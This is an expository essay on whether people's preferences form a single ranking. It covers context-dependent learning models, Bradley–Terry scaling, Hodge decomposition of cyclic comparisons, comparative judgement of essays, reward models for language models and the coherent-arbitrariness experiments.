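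Consistency and transitivity matter under any theory, because someone who violates either has no single ranking of the options as we have described them. Balanced exposure matters only if people judge things by their track record. A guest who remembers exactly how champagne tastes can compare it with cider even if they have had champagne less often. We should therefore worry more about unequal exposure when people choose between brands they can't examine than between drinks they can taste.

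### Why experiments often find a single ranking

In the standard textbook account of a consumer, every option is always available, so no context contains one option without the other and exposure is automatically balanced. Experimenters also tend to balance exposure by showing each participant all the items equally often, unless they are studying the effects of context or experience. When the options are sums of money, participants have spent years learning to pick the larger number, so their preferences are consistent and transitive.

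Srivastava and Schrater conclude that economists have mostly studied people in settings where a single ranking works well. Researchers who assume that every option is always available also have little reason to run experiments in which some options are unavailable. They then keep finding that preferences are stable, and they can deal with the occasional exception by adjusting an axiom.

This explanation is plausible, but it limits what we can learn from such experiments. A person who always prefers £20 to £10 may only be following the order of the numbers, and she has no such order to follow when she chooses between pie and brownies. Showing her coffee and matcha ten times each doesn't balance her exposure if she drinks coffee every day and has never tried matcha. An experimenter can control her whole history with the items only if they are new to her, as invented symbols would be.

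People may not learn values that they can carry from one context to another. According to *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, recent studies have found that human learning depends heavily on context. In the learning model it describes, people estimate the average value of each context and judge outcomes against that average. A small loss can then count as a gain in a context where they expected a larger loss.

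Orderly choices don't show that people had a ranking before they started choosing. Srivastava and Schrater compare their result with "coherent arbitrariness", the finding that people are very bad at working out what something is worth but respond sensibly to changes once they have settled on a figure. In their model, the starting figure comes from experience, and it only looks arbitrary to an observer because everyone's experience is different.

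Outside the laboratory, exposure depends on what people can afford and what their local shops sell. Srivastava and Schrater give the example of people on low incomes who never come across luxury goods. In their model, a comparison a person has never made provides no evidence, so she has no reason to choose a luxury over something that has served her well. A richer person with the same tastes could have a different ranking just because she has seen more of the options. Srivastava and Schrater expect such differences to produce lasting departures from the standard economic predictions wherever the market keeps exposure unequal. They say it is an open question whether competition would remove the differences in other markets.

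### Four cafés that meet all three conditions

The three conditions, as the 2015 paper lists them, aren't quite enough. The following example is not Srivastava and Schrater's. A woman goes to four cafés equally often, and each sells two cakes. She likes doughnuts best, then apple pie, then brownies, then carrot cake. Here is how often she has found each cake acceptable:

| | Doughnut | Apple pie | Brownie | Carrot cake |
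|---|---|---|---|---|
| First café | | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Second café | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Third café | | | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fourth café | 0.9 | | | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

In every café, she prefers the cake that is higher in her order, so her preferences are consistent and transitive. Each cake is on sale in two cafés, so for any two cakes, she has seen the first without the second as often as the second without the first. But the brownie's average is well above the pie's. If all four cafés count equally, the model predicts that she will choose the brownie over the pie, although she prefers the pie in the only café that sells both.

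The model normally gives more weight to a remembered menu that matches the present one. Suppose she goes back to the first café, whose menu counts fully because it matches exactly, while a menu that shares one cake with it counts *w* times as much. The scores are then:

*R*(pie) = (0.6 + 0.2*w*) ÷ (1 + *w*)

*R*(brownie) = (0.4 + 0.9*w*) ÷ (1 + *w*)

The brownie scores higher than the pie whenever 0.7*w* is more than 0.2, or *w* is above 2/7 (about 0.29). In Srivastava and Schrater's 2015 formula, a menu that shares one of the two cakes counts half as much as an exact match, so *w* is one half. The brownie then scores 0.57 and the pie 0.47. Their 2012 rule also makes *w* one half if only these four cakes exist. With twenty cakes, that rule makes *w* 0.9, which widens the gap between the two scores.

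### What the proof assumes

The proof in Srivastava's dissertation, for the 2012 version of the model, relies on more than the three conditions. In the example of the pie and the brownie, cafés that sell neither don't affect either average, so we can ignore them. Srivastava assumes that every option turns up equally often, so with balanced exposure both averages divide by the same total weight. He then only has to show that the pie has more successes.

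When both cakes are on sale, only the pie can succeed of the two, because the 2012 version marks only the best option in each context. In other contexts, the pie beats every cake that the brownie beats, by transitivity. Srivastava also assumes that each menu is a random selection from all the options and that the number of observations grows without limit. Under these assumptions, the pie and the brownie are eventually compared with the same rivals, so the pie must win at least as often as the brownie.

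The woman's four menus are not a random selection. Her pie appeared alongside a doughnut, which she likes more, and her brownie appeared alongside a carrot cake, which she likes less. The pie's average is low and the brownie's is high because of these alternatives.

We can't repair the example just by marking the best cake in each café, as in the 2012 version. The pie and the brownie would each be the best cake in one of their two cafés, so they would tie when the cafés count equally. With six cakes and nine cafés selling two each, the brownie can come out ahead of the pie. Suppose the pie is sold once with the brownie and once with each of two better cakes, the brownie is also sold once with each of two worse cakes, and each better cake is sold once with each worse one. Every cake is then on sale in three cafés, but the brownie is the best cake in two of its three and the pie in only one.

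In 2012, Srivastava and Schrater required balanced exposure only in the limit of infinite data, and called that restriction "stringent and putatively implausible". The 2015 list omits the limit, so a researcher can check the condition against a real person's history. But in a finite history, options can appear equally often without having appeared alongside the same alternatives.

Srivastava and Schrater also see an advantage for their model over Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based theory, because theirs doesn't require a person to have made every relevant comparison. In the four cafés, however, the trouble arises because the woman has never seen a pie beside a carrot cake or a brownie beside a doughnut.

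### Matching the rivals

Suppose two more cafés open. In one, she finds pie acceptable 90% of the time and carrot cake 10%. In the other, she finds the doughnut acceptable 90% of the time and the brownie 10%. The pie now averages (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.57, and the brownie (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.47. The pie ranks above the brownie again because each has now been offered alongside both a doughnut and a carrot cake.

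We can infer little from a choice unless we know the alternatives. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* describes Alice, who orders a boxed lunch that includes an eggplant sandwich. We might infer that she strongly prefers eggplant sandwiches if hers was the only box with one, but if every box had one, we could infer nothing about how much she likes them. Similarly, if we have only seen someone choose a brownie over carrot cake, we can't infer that they would choose it over pie.

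Matching the rivals is enough in the 2012 version, but the 2015 version needs one more assumption. Suppose that, when pie is offered beside carrot cake, the woman finds the pie acceptable only 55% of the time and the carrot cake 45%. She still prefers pie, so her order hasn't changed, but the pie's average falls to 0.45 and the brownie leads again if all the cafés count equally. The three conditions restrict which of two cakes she prefers, but not how often she finds each acceptable. To guarantee the right order, she must also find the pie acceptable at least as often as the brownie beside each rival, and the menus with matching rivals must have equal weight.

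An experimenter can separate the effect of an option's payoff from the effect of its alternatives by presenting two equal options alongside different alternatives. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* describes how Pompilio and Kacelnik did this with starlings. In one context, the birds learned two signals that brought food after 5 or 10 seconds. In another, the delays were 10 and 20 seconds. The signals appeared one at a time, so the birds made no choices during training. They were then offered the two 10-second signals together. A bird that had learned only the delays would have no reason to prefer either, while a bird that had learned only ranks would pick the one from the second context, where it had been the faster signal.

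Like the brownie and the pie, the options that Palminteri's participants misjudged had been paired with different alternatives. If the participants saw both pairs equally often, all four options appeared equally often. An experimenter who checked only how often each option appeared would therefore have expected a single ranking, but participants tended to choose a punishing option over a rewarding one.

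### Counting the exceptions

Hardly anyone's choices will meet the conditions exactly, so Srivastava and Schrater also propose a graded version. A researcher takes a sample of *N* choices and counts those that break consistency (*n*) and those that break transitivity (*n′*). The preferences are "α-complete" and "β-transitive", where α = *n*/*N* and β = *n′*/*N*. If 30 of a diner's 1,000 choices break consistency and 10 break transitivity, α is 0.03 and β is 0.01. Lower values of both mean she is closer to the consumer of standard economics.

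Counting exceptions is more useful than a yes-or-no test, because a ranking with a few exceptions can still predict most of what someone does. But a rare exception can still be important. If only one menu in a hundred includes frog legs, a single ranking will predict the wrong dish every time the diner visits a restaurant that serves them, even though her switch to steak will hardly affect α.

The graded version also doesn't measure exposure. The woman who visits the four cafés scores zero on both measures, the best possible result, yet the model still ranks the brownie and pie in the wrong order for her. A researcher who uses the count should therefore also record which options each person has seen, how often, and alongside which alternatives.

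### Choosing between one ranking and several

If the ranking changes with context, assuming a single one produces errors in the less common contexts. Suppose the diner eats 80% of her meals in modest restaurants, where she finds salmon acceptable 70% of the time and steak 30%, and the rest in good ones, where the figures are reversed. Over all her meals, salmon averages 62% and steak 38%. A good restaurant that relied on these averages would stock up on salmon for customers who mostly want steak.

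The opposite mistake is to use a separate ranking for each menu when one would do. Suppose a café's customers choose pie over brownies 60% of the time, whatever else is on display. The owner has records of ten such choices for each of twenty displays. By chance, brownies will come out ahead on about three of the twenty, and he may rearrange his counter to exploit an effect that doesn't exist. Separate rankings also can't tell him how cakes from two different displays compare.

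The right choice depends on the options and on what people have seen:

- For sums of money that differ in nothing else, assume a single ranking. Fitting a separate one to each menu wastes data on an order that everybody already knows.
- For a fixed set of options that is always on offer, such as a canteen's six daily dishes, assume a single ranking of that set. Check again before using it for a menu with a seventh dish, since the new dish could reverse the order of two of the others.
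- For new items in an experiment, assume a single ranking if participants have met the items equally often and beside the same rivals. If only the number of appearances is equal, an item with weak rivals will seem better than it is.
- For items that people know from separate sets, such as two supermarkets' own brands, use one ranking for each supermarket. Combining them can put the best product of a poor range above the worst product of an excellent one.
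- For menus that reveal something about the options or bring good manners into play, use one ranking for each kind of menu, or describe the outcomes more fully. A single ranking of the names on the menu will predict salmon for a diner who has just heard about the frog legs, and will have a polite guest taking the last apple.
- For options that a person has never come across, leave them out of her ranking. A shop that mistakes her unfamiliarity for dislike may stop showing her the product, and her later purchases will then seem to prove the shop right.

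## Testing comparison data for a single ranking

The three conditions on experience are hard to check, because nobody keeps a record of everything a person has seen. Researchers often have only a list of comparisons, such as which of two essays a teacher preferred. They can build a scale from this list without asking anyone to rate any essay on its own, and they can test whether any scale fits the comparisons.

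### Building a scale from wins and losses

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that an item's apparent quality varies around a fixed average from one judgement to the next, and that a judge picks whichever item seems better at the time. Two items with similar averages each win about half the time, while an item with a much higher average nearly always wins. We can therefore estimate how far apart two items' averages are from how often one item beats the other.

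The Bradley–Terry model applies the same idea with a simpler formula. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a positive number called its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then:

*P*(A beats B) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

A drink with a strength of 7 beats a drink with a strength of 3 in 70% of comparisons, so its odds of winning are 7 to 3. An item's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, and the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring item wins. If the gap is 0, each item wins half the time. The higher-scoring item wins 73% of comparisons if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

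Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds multiply, so the odds that A beats C must be 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which means A wins about 84.5% of the time. If 80 out of 100 judges prefer A to C, the shortfall could easily be chance. If only 60 do, and the two 70% figures are accurate, no set of scores fits all three results.

The usual version of Thurstone's model, in which apparent quality follows a bell curve, predicts almost the same result, with A beating C about 85.3% of the time. Distinguishing that figure from 84.5% would take roughly 8,000 comparisons of A with C, so data can fit a scale well without determining the exact distances between items on it.

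This test requires people to compare A with C directly, because some scores will always fit the results for A with B and B with C. Comparing every pair among 20 items gives 190 results, but a scale has only 19 gaps between neighbouring scores, so the other 171 results can contradict it.

### What a good fit shows

Adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Statisticians choose one by convention, for example by making all the scores add up to 0. A drink with a positive score is then better than the average drink in the study, but every drink in the study may be disgusting. If two drinks have strengths of 7 and 3, the ratio gives only the odds that the first is preferred to the second. It does not mean that the first is 2.33 times as good.

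The gap between two scores depends on the judges as well as the items. If the judges start tasting more carefully, so that A beats B 90% of the time instead of 70%, the gap grows from 0.85 to 2.2, although the drinks are the same. If A always wins, no finite gap is large enough to fit the results.

A good fit doesn't show that judges consult a scale either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly whenever the winners and the losers come independently from two sources. Suppose a computer draws a "winner" from one list of cakes and a "loser" from another, and discards any draw in which the two are the same:

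| | Pie | Brownie | Carrot cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being drawn as the winner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of being drawn as the loser | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Pie beats brownie with odds of 0.5 × 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.5 to 1. Brownie beats carrot cake with the same odds, and pie beats carrot cake with odds of 6.25 to 1, which is 2.5 × 2.5. These results fit the formula perfectly, even though nobody tasted or compared the desserts.

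In the version of the model that Pukdee and colleagues study, each item has a separate score for each context. One set of scores could fit every choice in modest restaurants and another every choice in good ones, with salmon and steak ranked in opposite orders. To test for a single ranking in all contexts, a researcher has to collect comparisons in several contexts and check whether one set of scores fits them all.

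### A ranking without distances

Comparisons can rule out Bradley–Terry scores and still leave a clear order. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, distinguish three grades of transitivity for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, they require the following:

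| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | At least 60% |
| Strong transitivity | At least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry formula | About 85.7% |

A single ranking needs only weak transitivity. Strong transitivity holds in any model where the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores and rises with it. If A beats C 65% of the time, the order is still A, B, C, but no such model fits.

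Such results could still come from a scale with measurable distances, because some pairs may be harder to compare than others. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) describes a model in which each option has a fixed utility but the amount of random error depends on the pair. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A and C are so different that the error is four times as large when people compare them. A then beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, but A beats C only 62% of the time.

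If the error can take any size for any pair, we can choose whatever distances we like and adjust the errors to match. The model then fits any results that have a clear order, so the fit is no evidence for the distances. To test the distances, a researcher would need an independent measure of how difficult each comparison is, such as how long people take to decide.

### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and a cycle

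We can also measure how much of the data a scale accounts for. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses the Hodge decomposition to split a set of comparisons into a ranking part, which a list of scores could have produced, and a cyclic part, made up of loops such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method needs a margin for each comparison. "A beats B by 2" might mean that raters gave A two more stars on average, or that the logarithm of A's odds of beating B is 2.

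Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 1, and A ties with C. The margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. If each margin were the difference between two items' scores, the total would be 0, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. Even a ranking that allows ties can't fit these results. C ties with A, and A beats B, so C should rank above B, but B beats C.

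When judges have compared every pair equally often, an item's score in the ranking part is its average margin against all the items, counting 0 against itself. A gets (0 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2/3. B gets (−2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = −1/3, and C gets (0 − 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = −1/3. The ranking part therefore puts A one unit above B and C, which tie. The cyclic part is whatever remains:

| Comparison | Observed margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
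|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 5 | 2 | 3 |

These scores leave the smallest possible sum of squares unexplained. The cyclic part is 1 on each edge of the triangle and makes up 3/5 of the total sum of squares, so the best ranking accounts for only 2/5. Jiang and colleagues call this measure a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the margins are logarithms of odds and the cyclic part is zero, the Bradley–Terry formula fits exactly. The consistency rule for tables of ratios becomes the same test after taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

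Judges who had a scale would still produce a small cyclic part by chance. If the margins in our example are log odds and judges made 100 comparisons of each pair, the total of 3 around the loop is about seven times the typical chance error. With ten comparisons per pair, it is only about twice that error, so a cautious researcher would collect more data.

Checking triangles is enough when judges have compared every pair, but it can miss longer cycles when they haven't. Suppose six restaurants stand in a ring, and diners compare each one only with its two neighbours. Each restaurant could beat the next one round, forming a cycle with no triangles to check. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish local cycles, which show up in triangles, from global cycles like this one.

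We can use the distinction to judge how far to trust a ranking. In their example, food lovers may not consistently rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The cycles are local, so the ranking is reliable for foods that are far apart in it but not for those ranked close together.

### What is lost with the cyclic part

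If we keep only the ranking part of our example, B's win over C becomes a tie, and A's tie with C becomes a win for A. The ranking part can even reverse a result. If A had beaten B by 3 instead of 2, the ranking part would put C a third of a unit above B, although B beat C when judges compared them directly.

Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what caused the cycle. If chance errors caused it, C's tie with A is good evidence that C is better than B, which lost heavily to A. If people really prefer B when only B and C are on offer, a café that relies on the scores will serve them the drink they like less.

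The online essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by niplav, compares the Hodge decomposition with a method that reverses as few preferences as possible. For the shopper whose preferences among three boxes of ornaments form a cycle, the Hodge decomposition gives a three-way tie. The other method keeps two of her three preferences, but it can reverse any one of them, so it gives three possible rankings and no reason to choose between them. It also becomes impractical with many options, whereas the Hodge decomposition stays fast.

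Neither method always preserves the parts of a person's preferences that were already consistent. Someone might rank fruits consistently and cheeses consistently, but have cycles when she compares fruits with cheeses. Repairing those cycles can still change her order of the fruits. In niplav's tests on small sets of options, making the fewest changes kept such orders intact more often on average.

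### Fitting scores to data that have none

A computer will usually return Bradley–Terry scores even if the formula doesn't hold. Pukdee and colleagues state that it holds exactly when each item can be given a positive number so that, for every pair, the odds of judges preferring one item to the other equal the ratio of their numbers. If no such numbers exist, the usual fitting method will, with enough data, find the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that judges compared more often.

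We can see the effect by treating the margins of 2, 1 and 0 as logarithms of odds, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair:

| | Actual chance | Bradley–Terry fit | Hodge ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 88% | 68% | 73% |
| B beats C | 73% | 53% | 50% |
| A beats C | 50% | 70% | 73% |

The Bradley–Terry fit is wrong by 20 percentage points for every pair. It also puts B slightly above C, whereas the ranking part of the Hodge decomposition puts them level. Okahara and colleagues point out that the two methods differ on win–loss data because the fit minimises error in the probabilities, while the decomposition works on the margins.

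The scores also depend on which comparisons the researcher collects. If nobody compared A with C, scores of 3, 1 and 0 would fit the other two results perfectly but would predict that A beats C 95% of the time, when the true figure in the example is 50%.

More data doesn't solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues generated two artificial sets of comparisons, one that followed the Bradley–Terry formula and one that didn't, designed so that the same scores were the best fit for both. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to those best-fit scores in each case. But the predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the set that didn't follow the formula, compared with 2.8 for the set that did. A researcher who saw only that the scores had stabilised could easily think the model was right.

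Okahara and colleagues propose fitting the cycles along with the scores. In their model, the logarithm of the odds for each pair is the sum of a ranking part, a cyclic part and the effect of any known features of the pair. For 20 items, the ranking takes 19 numbers and the cycles take 171. That makes 190 in total, one for each pair, so the model could fit almost any data. They limit this by assuming that most of the cyclic part is close to zero and letting it grow only where the comparisons strongly support a cycle.

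The method gives the probability that the items meet each of the three grades of transitivity. If a full ranking isn't justified, it can sort the items into ordered groups. Okahara and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on two records of dominance among animals. Those records show which animal wins an encounter, but the same calculation applies to preferences.

### Cycles in one judge and cycles in a group

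A cycle in the data doesn't show that any judge has cyclic preferences. Suppose three friends rank drinks as follows:

| | First friend | Second friend | Third friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Beer | Tea | Coffee |
| Middle | Tea | Coffee | Beer |
| Worst | Coffee | Beer | Tea |

Two of the three friends prefer beer to tea, two prefer tea to coffee, and two prefer coffee to beer. Each friend has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. The Hodge decomposition of the pooled results has no ranking part. Jiang and colleagues note that a single person can face the same difficulty if she judges by several criteria. The shopper with the ornaments faces it because each colour of ball acts like one friend's vote.

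Pooled results can sometimes show that disagreement between people with different rankings doesn't fully explain a cycle. Any ranking of A, B and C makes either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" true. If every judgement comes from some ranking, and the same mix of judges compares each pair, the probabilities of the three statements must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, inclusive. For the three friends, they add up to exactly 2.

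In the example with margins of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which add up to 2.11. No mixture of rankings could produce them, however many judges took part. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a general form of this test, for any number of options, to study how language models choose between moral principles. A mixture can also come from one judge whose ranking changes from day to day, so a judge can pass the test without having a single ranking.

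Passing the test doesn't prove that each judge has a ranking on each occasion. Someone who follows the cycle from beer to tea to coffee two thirds of the time, and goes against it otherwise, produces the same figures as the three friends. To distinguish the cases, a researcher has to record who made each judgement and ask each person to compare all three pairs more than once.

Ranking three items at once also gives information that pairs can't. One group might split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and another between B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and A is nobody's favourite in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports more generally that we can't identify the different types of judge from pairwise results if we don't know which judge made which comparison.

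Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can always produce a group ranking and also meet a few conditions that seem reasonable. One condition is that the group's order of two options depends only on how its members rank those two. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) relaxes the conditions so that the group's preferences can depend on the menu of available options and on how people rank some options outside it. The group then need not have a single ranking that holds for all menus, even if every member has one.

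### Transitive preferences that change with the menu

A person can have transitive preferences and still judge differently when the set of options changes. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses partial orders, which are transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. In the simplest version, someone asked to rank all her options is equally likely to give any order that respects her preferences.

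Suppose a woman prefers doughnuts to pie but has no preference between brownies and either of them. If we offer her pie and brownies, she lists pie first half the time. If we add doughnuts, three lists respect her one preference:

- Doughnut, pie, brownie
- Doughnut, brownie, pie
- Brownie, doughnut, pie

Pie comes before brownies in only one of the three lists, so adding doughnuts has reduced the chance of that order from a half to a third. If she ranked nine cakes in a fixed order with pie last, and brownies were still unranked against all of them, the chance would be one in ten. Her underlying preferences never change and contain no cycle, but how often she lists pie before brownies depends on what else is on the menu.

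Li and colleagues call preferences context-independent if ranking a short menu directly gives the same probabilities as ranking everything and crossing out what isn't on the menu. The woman's lists don't meet this condition. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists, always meets it, because adding a cake never changes the relative odds of the others.

Li and colleagues also give each judge a separate partial order, linked to one for the whole group. In their tests on real data, including people's preferences between sounds, these models predicted better than existing ones. This supports allowing for gaps, but it doesn't show that people fill them at random. Li and colleagues use other versions of the model to allow for judges' errors.

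Another way to combine transitivity with context is to judge each option against everything a person might have had. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that this always gives a transitive order, whereas judging each pair as a separate menu can give a cycle. Here are three bets on tomorrow's weather, with each kind of weather equally likely:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
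|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| Second bet | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| Third bet | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Suppose a gambler minds missing out on £20 once more than missing out on £10 twice. She prefers the first bet to the second because the first pays £10 less in two kinds of weather, while the second pays £20 less in one. For the same reason, she prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. But if she compares each bet with whichever of the three pays most in each kind of weather, every bet has one shortfall of £20 and one of £10, so she is indifferent. A researcher who tested her only on pairs would find a cycle that disappears when the gambler considers all three bets together.

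### Marking essays and training language models

Some schools mark essays by having teachers choose the better of two at a time, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people are better at comparing two pieces of work than at giving each an absolute mark, and that standards can vary between markers who use a list of criteria.

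A hundred essays form 4,950 pairs, too many to compare. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 sets of comparative judgements, which found that about ten comparisons per item are usually enough for reliable scores. For a hundred essays that is 500 comparisons, since each comparison involves two essays.

The usual measure of reliability estimates how much of the variance in the scores reflects real differences rather than error. If the scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.8. This measure closely matches how well the scores from two halves of the same group of judges agree. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and tests of whether the measure tracks the true quality of the work have given mixed results. Choosing each new pair based on earlier results can also make the scores look more reliable than they are.

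High reliability is only weak evidence that the essays have a single ranking. If a school picks 500 pairs at random from 100 essays, only about 170 of the 161,700 possible triangles will have all three sides compared, usually only once each. In simulations with a moderate amount of error, Jayasinghe and colleagues could replace 30% of the judgements with coin tosses and recover the ranking almost as well, so scores can be useful even when many judgements are arbitrary. The scores also don't determine which essays deserve to pass. A school could set a pass mark by including some essays that examiners have already graded.

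Developers of language models such as ChatGPT use the same formula on a much larger scale. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the formula fails if people's preferences form cycles or if different people want different things. In an experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from each of four sources picked the better response in 74% to 82% of test pairs. However, another reward model, not people, had decided which responses were better. Even when the formula fits, scores for different prompts have no shared zero, because adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the comparisons. So if a poem written for one prompt scores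 higher than a recipe written for another, that doesn't show that people would prefer the poem.

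## Why people are reluctant to give up an absolute scale

People can easily mistake a poem's score for an absolute mark, because the number doesn't show which comparisons it came from. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) argues that even marks out of 100 form only an interval scale, with no fixed unit or zero.

Researchers who ask for comparisons instead of ratings often still assume an absolute scale. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) recommends asking people to compare options, because hardly anyone can say that they like a film "0.4 much" and because comparisons are usually more consistent over time. It then assumes that each option has a true utility, which people can't access directly but use whenever they compare.

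That assumption may only make the mathematics easier. Other people may have non-mathematical reasons for keeping the scale. Direct studies of their reluctance are hard to find, so we must infer its causes from related experiments and from argument. Even a complete explanation of why people believe in an absolute scale would not settle whether one exists, just as tracing someone's fear of snakes to her ancestors would not settle whether the snake in front of her is venomous.

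### Treating the familiar world as zero

In standard utility theory, moving the zero point changes no decision. The online essay *Choosing the Zero Point* suggests that people have one anyway, roughly at the level of the world they deal with every day. When they learn about terrible suffering nearby, they feel that the world has dropped far below zero, although it was just as bad before they knew.

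According to the essay, people often react by denying the news, by feeling too guilty to let themselves be happy, or by despairing of ever getting back to normal. It advises them to move the zero to the world as it now appears, so that anything they do to help counts as a gain. For example, most essays the writer had read about eating meat implied that the reader was a monster who must stop at once. One by Rob Bensinger used the same arguments but presented helping animals as an unusually promising opportunity, and it persuaded the writer to eat much less meat.

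Suppose a woman learns how farmed animals live, and now thinks the world is 100 points worse than she had believed. Here are her options, with made-up numbers:

| | Zero at the world she thought she lived in | Zero at the world as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | −100 | 0 |
| Eat less meat | −99 | 1 |
| Campaign for better farms | −90 | 10 |

Campaigning is the best option in both columns, by the same margin. Moving the zero shouldn't change what she does, though the news may, since she didn't know before that campaigning would help. But with the old zero, even her best option leaves her at −90, which may feel hopeless.

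The essay's claim that no choice changes applies only to a perfect utilitarian. For everyone else, the advice is useful because it changes what they do. The writer ate less meat, and according to the essay, the advice also relieves the feeling that one must never stop working. People may therefore keep a zero point because it lets them judge when they have done enough. A ranking of actions by how much good they do has no such point, because doing more nearly always ranks higher. This explanation is plausible, but the essay's only support for it is one person's experience.

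People can also use a zero to assign blame. Two passengers may agree about how much harm a train strike does but disagree about who is at fault. If one sets zero at normal service, she will think the strikers have taken something from the public, while if the other sets it at decent pay, he will think the employer took something from the strikers first. Each has a motive to present their zero as a fact rather than a choice.

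### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

People may also be reluctant because their judgements look as if they came from a scale even when the starting point is arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random procedure could turn either answer into a real purchase.

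These are the average prices for four of the products, with the students sorted into fifths by their two digits:

| Digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Third fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
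| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

In every row, the keyboard is worth more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. More than 95% of the students agreed with both orders. Yet students with the highest digits would pay more for the trackball than students with the lowest digits would pay for the keyboard.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so a student could agree or refuse to pay it for either wine. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the average wine, she has to price the rare one above $25 to be consistent. Her later answers are sensible because they fit her first, but this means they all depend on it.

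The students might have been unsure what the products were like, so Ariely and colleagues also used an unpleasant noise that people could sample. They asked some of their 132 participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in similar proportions, and nine rounds of practice didn't bring their prices together.

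Auctions didn't remove the influence of the first amount people considered either. In one experiment, participants who had first considered 10 cents bid an average of 67 cents for the longest noise, while those who had first considered a dollar bid $2.11. Bids within each auction grew more alike, but different auctions settled around different amounts. In another experiment, participants considered a different amount before pricing each of three noises. The first amount affected their price for the last noise more than the third amount did.

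People's rankings were steadier than their prices. Ninety students considered an amount based on their social security numbers, then said how much they would want to be paid to listen to longer noises. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. The students then ranked five minutes of the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The two groups' rankings of the noise didn't differ detectably.

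These results are stronger evidence against a fixed price for each thing than against a fixed ranking. But a ranking that includes sums of money does change. If the keyboard cost $30, a typical student with low digits would keep the money and one with high digits would buy the keyboard.

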